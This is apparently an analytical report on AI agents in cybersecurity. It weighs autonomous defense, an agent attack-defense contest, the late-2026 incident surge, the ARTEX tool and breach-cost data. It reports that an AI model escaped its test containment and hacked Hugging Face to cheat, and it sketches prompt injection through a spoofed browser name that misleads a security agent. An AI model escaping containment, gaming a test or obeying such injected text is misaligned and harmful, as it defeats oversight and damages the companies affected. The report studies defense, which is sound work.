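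How much this matters depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a company's monitoring raises 1,000 alerts a year, and five are real intrusions. An agent judges each alert correctly 99 percent of the time and immediately disconnects any machine it thinks an intruder has taken over. It will probably catch all five intrusions and wrongly disconnect about ten machines. If acting immediately rather than waiting an hour for a person saves $30,000 per intrusion, the agent saves about $150,000.

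On employees' laptops, a wrong disconnection costs $200 in lost work, so the ten mistakes cost $2,000 and the company should let the agent act. On the servers that take customers' payments, each mistake might cost $20,000, or $200,000 for all ten, and the company should keep a person in charge. But faster intruders make waiting more expensive. If the hour's delay costs $60,000 per intrusion, the agent saves about $300,000 and is worth using even on the payment servers.

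Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing reports about new threats, and judging other uses by how far an action reaches, what it affects, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can reverse it. The NCSC is itself building Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. In The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the agency says attackers with AI can already do weeks of reconnaissance and searching for flaws in minutes. Chismon expects automated defense to arrive, but he thinks nobody has yet solved how to make it safe, and he tells organizations not to wait for it.

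The argument is strong for installing patches and responding to intrusions. It is weaker for finding flaws and writing fixes, where a defender can test whether the exploit still works. Attackers also have nontechnical problems, such as laundering a ransom. And a company can change its approval rules so that security staff may patch certain systems at any time without asking again.

### A contest between attacking and defending agents

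*Cybersecurity AI* compares attack and defense directly, using a commercial training game in which two teams receive identical Linux machines with deliberate flaws. Each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. All four agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The researchers ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each and recorded 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense.

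| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when any patch counted as a success, but the advantage disappeared when the services also had to stay up. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep all their services available throughout. This supports Chismon's point about working on live systems, although some of the interruptions had causes other than the patch. Twelve matches ended in a draw. Of the 11 that had a winner, only three were decided by an attacker capturing a target file. The other eight were won by the team that kept its own services running better.

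There were 13 successful attacks and 11 defenses that kept every service available. These results are compatible with anything from a defender lead of about 14 percentage points to an attacker lead of about 22. Even the gap between 28 and 15 percent in the strictest comparison was not statistically significant.

Other features of the game make its results hard to apply to a company. Defenders could log in with full control of their machine, while attackers started with only its address. This advantage is realistic, and optimists emphasize it. But the defending agents also didn't need approval, had no customers whose service they might disrupt, and protected only one machine. On the other hand, 15 minutes is very little time to test a patch, and a company's systems usually have fewer obvious flaws than machines built for a game.

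The age of the model may matter most. Since then, models have gone from rarely taking full control of a training machine (one team in 46 managed it) to compromising the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in every completed run. They have surely become better at patching too, so the near parity between attack and defense in 2025 may have shifted in either direction. The researchers also developed the agent software used in the contest and recommend that defenders adopt such tools. An independent repeat of the contest with current models and longer matches would be very useful.

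### Catching intruders, and who uses agents to do it

A company that can't patch a flaw in time may still catch the intruder. In 2026, an AI model undergoing a test found an unknown flaw in the closed environment meant to contain it, escaped, and broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost immediately with the help of its own AI agents.

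This shows that automated detection can work against a capable automated intruder. But Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually skilled staff, and a model trying to cheat on a test may have less reason to hide than a thief does. Martin notes other intrusions that summer, in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means like reusing exposed passwords and keys. Companies could have stopped many of these intrusions by changing their passwords, without any defensive AI.

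Most security teams don't yet have agents like Hugging Face's. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey published in October 2026 by Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company.

| Use of AI agents for defense | Share of security teams |
|---|---|
| In active use | 25% |
| Closed pilot | 20% |
| Considering it within one to two years | 35% |
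| No plans | 20% |

The teams with agents used them mainly to look up information and rank alerts, and sometimes to block addresses or watch suspicious traffic. Few were willing to let an agent make larger decisions. "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow," one respondent said. Others worried about leaked data, regulation, cost and whether they could later reconstruct what an agent had done.

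Money seems to be less of an obstacle than trust. Thirty-five percent of respondents expected their budgets to grow by more than 10 percent over the next year, 15 percent expected a smaller rise, and none expected a cut. The respondents' organizations all have security teams, so adoption is probably lower among lagging companies that don't.

Slow adoption gives attackers an advantage that could be temporary. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a company that is still considering agents may take two years to install one. If models improve as much in those two years as they have since 2024, the company will be using old methods to defend itself against tools that don't exist today. Waiting still makes sense for uses where an agent would cause more damage than it prevents, as on the payment servers.

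### Defensive agents as entry points

Premise 1 also applies to defensive agents. They have to read hostile material to find evidence of an attack, and they often have wide access to the company's systems. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* warns that security agents built to test systems are vulnerable to prompt injection, even when a person works with them interactively. Handing over a task can set off many steps the person never sees, so the supervision may be weaker than it looks.

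For instance, a web server typically records the name each visitor's browser gives for itself, and a visitor can change that name to any text. An intruder could replace it with a message to the security agent that this traffic belongs to an approved test. If the agent treats that as true, it closes the alert. If the agent can also disconnect machines, a different message might get it to shut down the company's website without the intruder having to break in.

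Companies can limit this risk with narrow permissions, as they can for the retailer's refund agent. A company might let an agent that reads logs move alerts up the queue but never close them. A successful injection could then waste an analyst's time, but it couldn't hide an intrusion. But somebody would still have to look at every alert. At five minutes each, 1,000 alerts a day would take about 83 hours of work, or more than ten people's full-time jobs. That expense is why companies consider letting an agent close alerts.

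## Whether attacks have become more frequent

If attackers' costs have fallen faster than defenders', successful attacks should be rising. Most counts from the autumn of 2026 did rise, some steeply. But they cover different groups of victims, and few separate successful attacks from failed ones.

### What the counts miss

Nobody counts every intrusion, and many victims don't report them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 3,611 complaints about ransomware in 2025 (IC3, 2026). Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including response firms, police forces and insurance brokers. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025, and 48 percent of them, or over 10,000, involved ransomware. Verizon's cases come from 145 countries, while the FBI's complaints come mostly from Americans, so the gap between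 the two figures does not measure how many victims fail to report attacks.

The number of reported attacks can also rise without any increase in actual attacks. A company that installs better monitoring finds intrusions it would have missed before, and alarming news leads companies to investigate alerts they used to ignore. Verizon examines more breaches every year, but its total depends partly on which organizations contribute data.

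Firms that respond to breaches see only the victims who call them. Those victims are not a random sample of companies, because many small businesses can't afford such help.

Proving that an attacker used AI is even harder. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA finds that the new attack tools use familiar techniques against familiar flaws, only faster and on more targets at once. An investigator may therefore find the same traces a person would have left. Victims often know even less than investigators, yet IC3's analysts mark a complaint as related to AI only if the victim mentions AI, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. People may also wrongly attribute an attack to AI because it was very fast, which an ordinary script can be too.

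### Black October

People in the security industry call October 2026 "Black October". The best account is a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most of the firms reported large increases in breaches, and many put the rise at 30 to 100 percent.

| Firm | Reported change | Compared with |
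|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | five times as many calls from regular customers | not stated |
| Sygnia | three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Wiz | three times as many requests to investigate | not stated |
| Cisco | more than twice as many incidents | 2026 average |
| Kroll | up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | up by about two thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
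| LevelBlue | up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | up 41%, but severe cases level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | flat, but billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | flat | October 2025 |

Two of the three largest increases are in calls and requests, which can grow much faster than the number of victims. Suppose 100 victims each called one firm last year, and the firms took every case. This year there are 150 victims, and each calls two firms because the first is full. Calls triple to 300, although the number of victims has risen by only 50 percent. If the firms have staff for only 120 cases, the number of cases they handle rises by 20 percent, which understates the increase in victims.

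Some firms were certainly at full capacity. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that his company turned away as many victims on October 29 alone as it had from January to June. That comparison is weak evidence of how many attacks there were, because a firm turns away hardly anyone while it has spare staff.

The insurance broker Marsh counts incidents reported by its clients, so its figures don't depend on how many cases a response firm can take. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) gives 48 incidents for the last two weeks of May and 105 for the last two weeks of October. If the incidents were independent, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a gap, and the underlying rate would have risen by a factor of between 1.5 and 3.1. But they may not have been independent, since a break-in at one supplier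 can affect many clients in the same week. Counts from two fortnights also can't show whether May was unusually quiet or whether October is always busier.

### The firms that saw less

Rapid7, Sophos and Huntress also sell security services and would gain as much as their competitors from alarming figures, so their doubts are more credible.

Rapid7's vice president Christiaan Beek told Reuters that lower-level intrusions were spiking while severe incidents stayed level. He said total volume had climbed all year. If 20 of every 100 cases were severe a year earlier, and the total rose to 141 by October while severe cases stayed at 20, the severe share would have fallen from 20 to 14 percent. This is roughly what one would expect if AI made attacks easier to start but not much easier to finish, or if defenders were catching more intrusions early.

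Sophos had about as many incidents as a year before but billed 23 percent more hours, so the average incident took more work. Huntress mainly protects small and medium-sized businesses, so it should have been among the first to notice if AI were already making small companies worth attacking in large numbers, as premise 3 implies. One month without an increase at Huntress is weak evidence against the premise, but few other figures cover small companies.

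An exchange that Segal described suggests why completed extortions might not rise as fast as break-ins. A ransomware gang broke into an American firm, which agreed to pay. The gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently," and said it would return when it had capacity. It had apparently broken into more companies than it could collect from, like the imaginary gang whose staff could pursue only 12 break-ins a year. This is a single anecdote from a company that sells help to victims, but it fits the argument that collecting the money becomes the slow step once hacking is cheap.

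### The PHP flaws

Researchers using AI found two flaws, about ten years old, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that CISA had seen no attacks through the flaws as of October 21 but added them to its list of exploited flaws on October 26. Several European governments took websites offline while they dealt with the flaws.

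A flaw in so much software could by itself have caused a wave of break-ins that would fade as companies installed the fix. The timing suggests it may well have caused part of the surge. Marsh's two weeks in October almost exactly match the period after the disclosure, and Sygnia's worst day came three days after CISA confirmed attacks.

The flaws explain the whole month's increase less well. If the attacks through PHP began on October 26, they would have had to raise a firm's caseload to about four times the normal rate for the last six days of the month to increase its October total by 60 percent. If they began on October 21, the caseload would have had to be about 2.7 times the normal rate. Attackers might have known about the flaws earlier, but no source reports that they did.

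Other evidence suggests causes besides the PHP flaws. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), officials from Britain's NCSC describe "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, before anyone had published the PHP flaws. They say the attacks they saw used known weaknesses that organizations should have fixed sooner. None of the firms in Reuters's survey published October figures without the PHP cases. If those cases made up half of the 57 additional incidents at Marsh's clients, October's total without them would still be about 60 percent above May's.

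Even a surge caused entirely by PHP would be some evidence of AI's effect on attacks, because AI helped find the flaws. The surge would then resemble the early years of the model with a backlog of old flaws, in which the attackers' gains were temporary. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, makes a similar comparison with a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. How long the surge lasts would depend on how many more ten-year-old flaws remain and how fast companies patch them.

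### Longer records

Ransomware was already increasing before October. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) shows that ransomware incidents reported to the company rose 38 percent between July and September compared with the previous quarter. Each of those three months had more incidents than any month of the previous quarter. The increase could partly reflect new customers, but gangs also named more victims on leak sites, where they post names to press victims for payment. They named 2,798 victims in the quarter, 66 percent more than a year earlier.

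Leak sites mostly list victims who haven't paid, so the lists can grow because more victims refuse to pay. But refusals can't easily explain all of this increase. Verizon found that 69 percent of ransomware victims didn't pay in the year to October 2025. If gangs list everyone who refuses, and every victim in 2026 refused, the lists would grow by only 45 percent without more attacks. The rest of the increase would require about 15 percent more attacks. This minimum is uncertain because gangs sometimes invent victims or list old ones again.

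Verizon's data ends a year before Black October, so it can't confirm the surge, but it shows how exposed companies were beforehand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that intruders got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent the year before, while the share that began with stolen passwords and other credentials fell from 22 to 13 percent.

Verizon suggested that this might be an early sign of attackers using AI. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) argues that the data predates the boom in AI-assisted searches for flaws, and attributes the change to slow patching. The patching figures support that explanation. Companies fully fixed 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of those under attack, down from 38 percent, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. But the typical company also had 50 percent more of these flaws. A company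 that fixed 38 of 100 flaws in one year and 39 of 150 in the next would match both the lower percentage and the higher total, so companies may have been patching about as much as before while the work grew.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of attacks in which criminals or spies reportedly used AI. Miessler (2026) says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he built it to find out how much attackers really use AI. By November 17, 2026, the list held 289 reports.

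| Year | Reports | AI did part of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 (45%) |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200 reports, two and a half times as many as 2025. But according to the site, its counts show "what got noticed and written up", which can differ from what happened. Miessler assembled the list in autumn 2026, when recent cases were easier to find than old ones, and he expects it misses some attacks and gets others wrong. Only 57 of the 289 reports come from two or more independent publishers. The list also covers much more than break-ins at companies. One of its first entries is a fake kidnapping call made with a cloned voice.

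The last column is more informative than the totals. Growing press interest in AI would add reports of every kind, but it wouldn't by itself raise the share in which AI ran part of the attack from 16 to 45 percent. Journalists and security firms may prefer to write about the most automated attacks, so the true share is probably lower. The list is still good evidence that attackers have moved from asking a model for help to letting it run part of the attack.

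### ARTEX

Much of the newest evidence concerns ARTEX, a free program that a developer released in July 2026 for testing a company's defenses. *Hours To Break In, Months To Blocklist* (Hinton, 2026) describes ARTEX as running on an outside AI model, most often a Chinese one such as DeepSeek. It divides the work among eight agent roles and gives them scanning tools and a web browser. Attackers were using it by August. From late September, someone used it to break into at least seven South Korean banks and lenders, exposing data on about 67,000 people.

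The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, but copies had already spread. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and professional testers run some of these panels, so the count is a better measure of the tool's spread than of crime.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of December 5, extends the warning about ARTEX to similar tools. (The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order has the agency write that for artificial intelligence, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).) According to the notice, attackers have used such tools since at least October against government, law enforcement and other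 critical organizations around the world. The FBI doesn't give the number of incidents. CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States but doesn't separate attempts from break-ins.

The number of reported attacks could vary greatly depending on whether an agency counts targets or break-ins. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign by a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organizations and planted malware at nine of them. An agency would report more than 200 attacks by the first measure and nine by the second.

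### Did AI cause the rise?

The evidence that attackers use AI is strong. Besides the ARTEX cases, Beazley Security investigated an intrusion in which AI agents did most of the work and left files with notes on each stage. CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which a person picked the target and asked an AI agent for a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

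Attacks also probably rose in the second half of 2026. Response firms, a broker and leak sites all recorded increases, and these sources have different biases. The size of the rise is much less certain, especially for the most damaging attacks.

It is plausible that AI caused the increase, but this is much harder to show. Meredith Schnur of Marsh told Reuters that "we could attribute AI to a significant number" of the incidents its clients reported. This is an expert's impression, and Marsh did not publish a count. She also named victims' slower containment as a cause.

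Some attackers who use AI would have attacked without it, so even an exact count of AI-assisted attacks would not show how many attacks AI caused. Suppose incidents rise from 100 to 150, and attackers used AI in 60 of the 150. If half of those 60 would have happened anyway, there would have been 120 incidents without AI. AI then accounts for 30 of the 50 additional incidents, and something else explains the other 20.

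AI can also increase attacks by people who don't use it, because software makers that search their code with AI publish more fixes for attackers to study. Beazley Security reports that Microsoft issued more than 900 fixes in September, compared with a usual 50 to 150, and that the number of newly published flaws rose by nearly 80 percent in one quarter. Beazley tracks intruders who compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what changed. Over the same quarter, the share of its ransomware cases that began with a software flaw rose from 14 to 28 percent. A company could protect itself against those attacks by patching faster, whether or not the attackers used agents.

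The next few months of incident counts should help show what caused the surge. If the PHP flaws or the flood of fixes caused most of it, incidents should decline as companies catch up. If cheap agents caused it, incidents should stay high or keep climbing after the old flaws are gone.

### Company agents as the way in

Hardly any of this evidence concerns the agents that companies install. *AI Hacking Incidents* covers attackers who use AI, so it would exclude an intruder who fooled a company's agent with a message written without AI. In its notice, the FBI warns of prompt injection and recommends that no system that reads outside material make payments or change records without human approval, but it describes no actual case.

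Few of the ransomware cases in Beazley Security's breakdown could have begun with a fooled AI agent. Among cases where the company could tell how the intruder got in, 47 percent began with stolen credentials, 28 percent with a flaw in a system open to the internet and 19 percent with malware, usually after a fake error page had tricked an employee into running a command. All other methods together made up about 6 percent.

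These categories could hide attacks in which company agents played a different role. If an intruder steals an agent's token, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts, an investigator would probably record a stolen credential or a breach at a supplier. The FBI warns that intruders are taking over service accounts and tokens because activity through them blends into normal business. In October, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX to take over accounts belonging to ConnectWise applications, and reached customers' systems through those accounts. Nothing in the reports indicates that the accounts belonged to AI agents.

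Investigators could fill this gap with little extra work by recording whether a stolen account belonged to an agent and whether the agent had more access than its task required. Until they do, no one can tell from incident counts whether companies with agents have more break-ins than similar companies without them.

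## What a breach costs

The best-known figures on the cost of a breach come from a yearly study that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts and IBM sponsors and analyzes. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million, up 12 percent from the year before. IBM's press release *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) describes a growing imbalance in which criminals can launch attacks for thousands of dollars while breaches cost millions. That comparison does not measure the cost asymmetry between attack and defense.

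### The 602 breaches

Ponemon's researchers interviewed people at 602 organizations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains the method. The researchers estimate how much each organization spent on detecting the breach, notifying people and dealing with the aftermath, and how much business it lost, including the value of customers who left. They leave out very small and very large breaches. The breaches in the 2026 sample range from about 2,600 to about 115,000 stolen records.

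Attackers used AI in about a quarter of the malicious breaches in the *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026), and those breaches cost $6 million on average. Only 55 percent of all the breaches were malicious, and the rest came from human error or IT failures. AI-enabled attacks therefore made up about one breach in seven, or roughly 83 organizations. All other breaches must have averaged about $4.8 million. Nearly half of the AI-enabled attacks were deepfake impersonations, in which a criminal uses AI to imitate someone's voice or face, so most of this group probably has little to do with agents that break in by themselves.

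The higher cost may also reflect which companies were attacked. Most AI-enabled attacks hit critical infrastructure, especially finance and energy, and the average breach at a financial company cost $6.3 million, whether or not AI was involved. If half of the AI-enabled breaches were at financial companies and the other half cost $4.8 million each, their average would be about $5.6 million even if AI added nothing to the cost.

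Although breach costs rose elsewhere, IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that the British average fell from £3.29 million to £3.13 million, and suggests that investment in security helped. But the national samples are small. About 48 British organizations took part in 2025, and IBM (2026) gives a sample of 34 for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg in 2026. In a sample of 48, a single breach costing £8 million less would lower the average by about as much as the British figure fell.

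### Attacks on companies' AI

According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), 21 percent of the organizations reported an attack on their AI models or applications, up from 13 percent a year earlier. This bears more directly on premise 1 than anything in the incident counts, though "AI applications" includes much besides agents. The rise could also come from wider adoption. If 60 percent more companies had AI applications to attack, the share would have risen about this much with no change in the risk to each.

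Of the organizations that suffered such an attack, 92 percent lacked proper access controls on their AI. That figure means little unless we know how common such controls are among the other organizations. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) says that only 40 percent of all the organizations used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls, 32 percent of the organizations without them had an attack on their AI, compared with 4 percent of those with them. This large difference fits the argument that companies can limit the risk that agents add, but it is probably an overestimate, because a company that has just had an attack is more likely to judge its own controls improper.

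The most common causes were weaknesses in connected software and badly configured cloud services, at 27 percent each. These causes resemble the Salesloft Drift thefts more than EchoLeak. Prompt injection attacks cost $5.89 million on average, but if they belong to the same list of causes, they made up at most 27 percent of about 126 cases, so the average would be based on 34 breaches at most.

Half of the organizations used agents to hunt for intruders and respond to them, but only 18 percent used agents to find and manage flaws. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) calls managing flaws the task best suited to agents, and the evidence for automated defense is also strongest there.

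### What a study of victims can't show

Every organization in the study had a breach, so the study can't measure how often breaches happen. An effective defense can also raise the average cost of a breach by preventing mostly small ones. Suppose a group of companies has 100 breaches a year. Ninety cost $1 million each and ten cost $40 million each, for a total of $490 million and an average of $4.9 million. A new defense then stops 60 of the small breaches. The total falls to $430 million, but the average more than doubles, to $10.75 million, because the large breaches now make up a quarter of the cases instead of a tenth.

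The same problem affects IBM's main finding in favor of defensive AI. Organizations that used security AI and automation extensively had breach costs $1.93 million lower than organizations that used none, and they found and contained breaches 65 days sooner. Faster containment may plausibly save money, but organizations that can afford these tools can probably also afford good staff, who may account for some of the difference.

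Suppose breaches average $4 million at well-staffed companies and $6 million at others, whether or not they use security AI. If the two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of the well-staffed companies use security AI but 20 percent of the others do, breaches will average $4.4 million for users and $5.6 million for nonusers. That $1.2 million difference is more than half of IBM's gap, even though AI has no effect on costs in this example.

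The 2025 edition shows that staffing matters. Breaches cost an average of $5.22 million at organizations with a serious shortage of security skills and $3.65 million at those with little or no shortage. That gap of $1.57 million is not much smaller than the $1.9 million gap for security AI. There were similar gaps for building security into software development ($1.13 million) and for software that collects and analyzes security alerts ($920,000). The four gaps very likely overlap, because they measure many of the same well-run companies. Adding them up would suggest that a company could save $5.5 million by improving on all four, which is more than the $4.44 million that an average breach cost in 2025.

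In the 2025 edition, IBM calls the link between AI and lower costs a correlation and says that the analysis omits variables. It also says that the sample isn't scientific, so margins of error can't be calculated, and that it leans toward organizations with more mature security programs. Ponemon recruits a different sample each year, so part of the 12 percent rise may come from a change of participants. IBM also sells data security products and services of the kind the report recommends. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want the same result from a source that doesn't sell them.

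The data end in February 2026, before Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview and well before the attacks of October. Ponemon surveyed the same organizations again in May, and 456 responded. Of those, 85 percent planned to spend more on security after learning what the newest models could do, whereas 64 percent in the original study had planned to spend more because of their own breach. These are intentions, but they suggest defenders' costs will rise even at companies where the new models never cause a breach.

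### When a few losses are enormous

Suppose ten companies each have a breach. Nine lose $100,000 each and one loses $49 million. The average is $4.99 million, the same as IBM's, though none of the ten lost anything close to it. The median, the middle value when the losses are ranked, is $100,000. If the one large loss is $55 million the next year and the other nine stay the same, the average rises by 12 percent, and someone who saw only that figure in a headline could conclude that breaches had become more expensive for most companies.

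IBM's average should be less erratic than this because the study leaves out very large breaches, but those breaches may account for most of the money lost. The insurer AXA XL analyzed more than 300 claims from a decade and found that claims above $1 million made up 88 percent of its losses, according to FF News' *Large Loss Claims Account for 88% of All Its Global Cyber Losses*. A 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production and cost £1.9 billion (Insurance Journal, 2026). That equals the cost of about 600 average British breaches, roughly as many as there are organizations in IBM's worldwide sample.

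The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that studies security losses, has criticized Ponemon's averages for years. In *Exaggeration per record*, it challenges the average cost per stolen record, which companies multiply by their own number of records to predict a loss. Even for breaches of the size Ponemon studies, there is about a 74 percent chance that the error is at least as large as the prediction. Cyentia recommends giving the median and an extreme value, such as the loss that only one breach in twenty exceeds.

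The median alone would also mislead a company, because expected loss depends on the average cost, which includes rare disasters. If each of the ten companies had faced the same one-in-ten risk of the $49 million loss, a security budget based on the $100,000 median would have been far too small.

### Public records

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses losses from court cases, company filings and other public records. For 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the average was $14 million. Larger companies lose more, and the difference is greatest for the worst losses.

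| Company's yearly revenue | Median loss | One loss in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |

The median loss for companies with over $10 billion in revenue is only six times that for companies with under $100 million, so the smaller companies lose a much larger share of their revenue.

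Recent median losses depend heavily on who collects the data. Losses recorded for 2024 had a median of $950,000. In Cyentia's model of the long-term trend, the 2024 median is $2.9 million, 15 times the 2008 level after inflation. Another set of 2024 losses, gathered from news coverage, had a median of $28.5 million because journalists write about the largest incidents. Most incidents in the public records have no loss figure, and the figures that exist mostly leave out indirect costs such as damage to a company's reputation.

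The trends also differ by attack type and industry. The median ransomware loss rose about 20-fold from 2008 to 2024, to $3.2 million. Over the same period, the 90th-percentile loss from system intrusions fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. In retail, the median loss fell from $6.5 million to $142,000. Cyentia suspects that chip cards and the card industry's security rules limited how much useful data thieves could steal from shops. If so, these measures made breaches less costly even when they didn't prevent them.

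### Insurance claims

Insurers know what they paid, so their figures depend less on memory and guesswork. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* analyzes American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, and about 38,000 of the claims led to a payment. Losses exceeded $83,000 in half of the paid claims, $920,000 in one in ten, and $5 million in one in forty. Verizon says the average loss is in the seven figures but refuses to publish the exact number, partly so that language models won't repeat it.

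The median loss rose from about $60,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, an increase of nearly 50 percent after adjusting for the 23 percent rise in consumer prices. Most of that increase came before attackers had capable agents. For companies with less than $25 million in revenue, the median was $38,000, but one loss in forty exceeded 7 percent of a year's revenue.

Individual insurers report very different changes in claim size for 2025. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the insurer's average American claim from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled to about $4.4 million, while claims from small and medium-sized businesses stayed about the same size. Coalition's average claim fell 19 percent to $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

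| Losses covered | Median | Average | Extreme losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews at 602 breached organizations, 2025–26 | — | $4.99 million | left out |
| Public records, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14 million | 1 in 20 above $32 million |
| American insurance claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | over $1 million | 1 in 40 above $5 million |
| The same, revenue above $250 million | $283,000 | — | 1 in 40 above $22 million |
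| Chubb's largest American customers, 2025 | — | $4.4 million | — |
| Coalition's customers, 2025 | — | $116,000 | — |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cost. In a Ponemon Institute post (2015), Larry Ponemon answered Verizon's criticism of his method by arguing that insurance claims leave out indirect costs, which may be the larger part of the total. Verizon agrees that its figures are a minimum, since policies have limits and don't pay for a damaged reputation. The study also leaves out claims that paid nothing because the loss was below the deductible, and including those would lower the median. Ponemon looks only at breaches with thousands of stolen records, while many insurance claims are for small frauds. Coalition puts its average claim for a hijacked email account at $27,000.

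Unlike IBM's data, Coalition's include customers who had no claim, because Coalition is their insurer. In 2025, 1.54 percent of its policyholders made a claim, a rate 3 percent higher than in 2024. Multiplying that rate by the average claim gives an expected loss of about $1,790 per policyholder, 17 percent less than in 2024. IBM's average breach cost rose 12 percent in roughly the same period. Coalition's customers are probably mostly small businesses, and 2025 was before the strongest models, so the fall in expected losses doesn't contradict the surge of October 2026.

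The insurer Resilience attributes 7 percent of this year's losses to known software flaws, down from 25 percent in late 2024, in its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026). Yet in Verizon's breach data, the share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose to 31 percent. Both can be right if intrusions through flaws have become more common but cause smaller losses, or if a few large claims of another kind dominated at Resilience. Resilience's figures also stop before the PHP flaws became public.

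### Why breach cost is not cost asymmetry

Write expected loss as P × C, breach probability times breach cost. If neither side's spending changes C, then C appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the cost asymmetry and cancels out:

cost asymmetry = −(∂P/∂A) ÷ (∂P/∂D).

Suppose spending another $1,000 on attack raises the yearly chance of a breach by 0.1 percentage points, and spending another $1,000 on defense lowers it by 0.05 points. Defenders must then spend two dollars to offset each additional dollar of attack. If a breach costs $5 million, the attacker's $1,000 adds $5,000 to the expected yearly loss, and the defender's $1,000 removes $2,500. If a breach costs $10 million, both amounts double and the ratio is still two. A more expensive breach gives a company reason to spend more on defense, but it doesn't by itself favor either side.

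IBM's contrast between thousands and millions is therefore weak evidence about whether attack is cheaper than defense. A company might lose $5 million to a $5,000 attack because nobody spent an hour installing a patch. The loss would be a thousand times the cost of the attack, but preventing it would have cost almost nothing.

C matters when a defense limits the damage, as backups do. IBM's $1.93 million would measure such an effect if security AI caused the saving. Suppose 100 companies each pay $50,000 a year for security AI, and two of them have a breach that year. The two save $3.86 million in total, but the 100 companies pay $5 million. At a 2 percent yearly chance of a breach, the tools save money overall only if they cost less than $38,600 per company a year, unless they also prevent breaches. A study of breached organizations leaves out the 98 that paid and had no breach.

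### Data that would give the ratio

The defenders' half of the ratio could be measured with data on what companies spend on each defense, whether or not they have a breach, and how much that spending changes their losses. An insurer could give a defensive tool to a random half of its customers, so that the comparison wouldn't be skewed by well-run companies choosing better tools. Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders. At its 2025 claim rate, 50,000 customers without the tool would make about 770 claims. If the tool prevented a fifth of claims, the other 50,000 would make about 616, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

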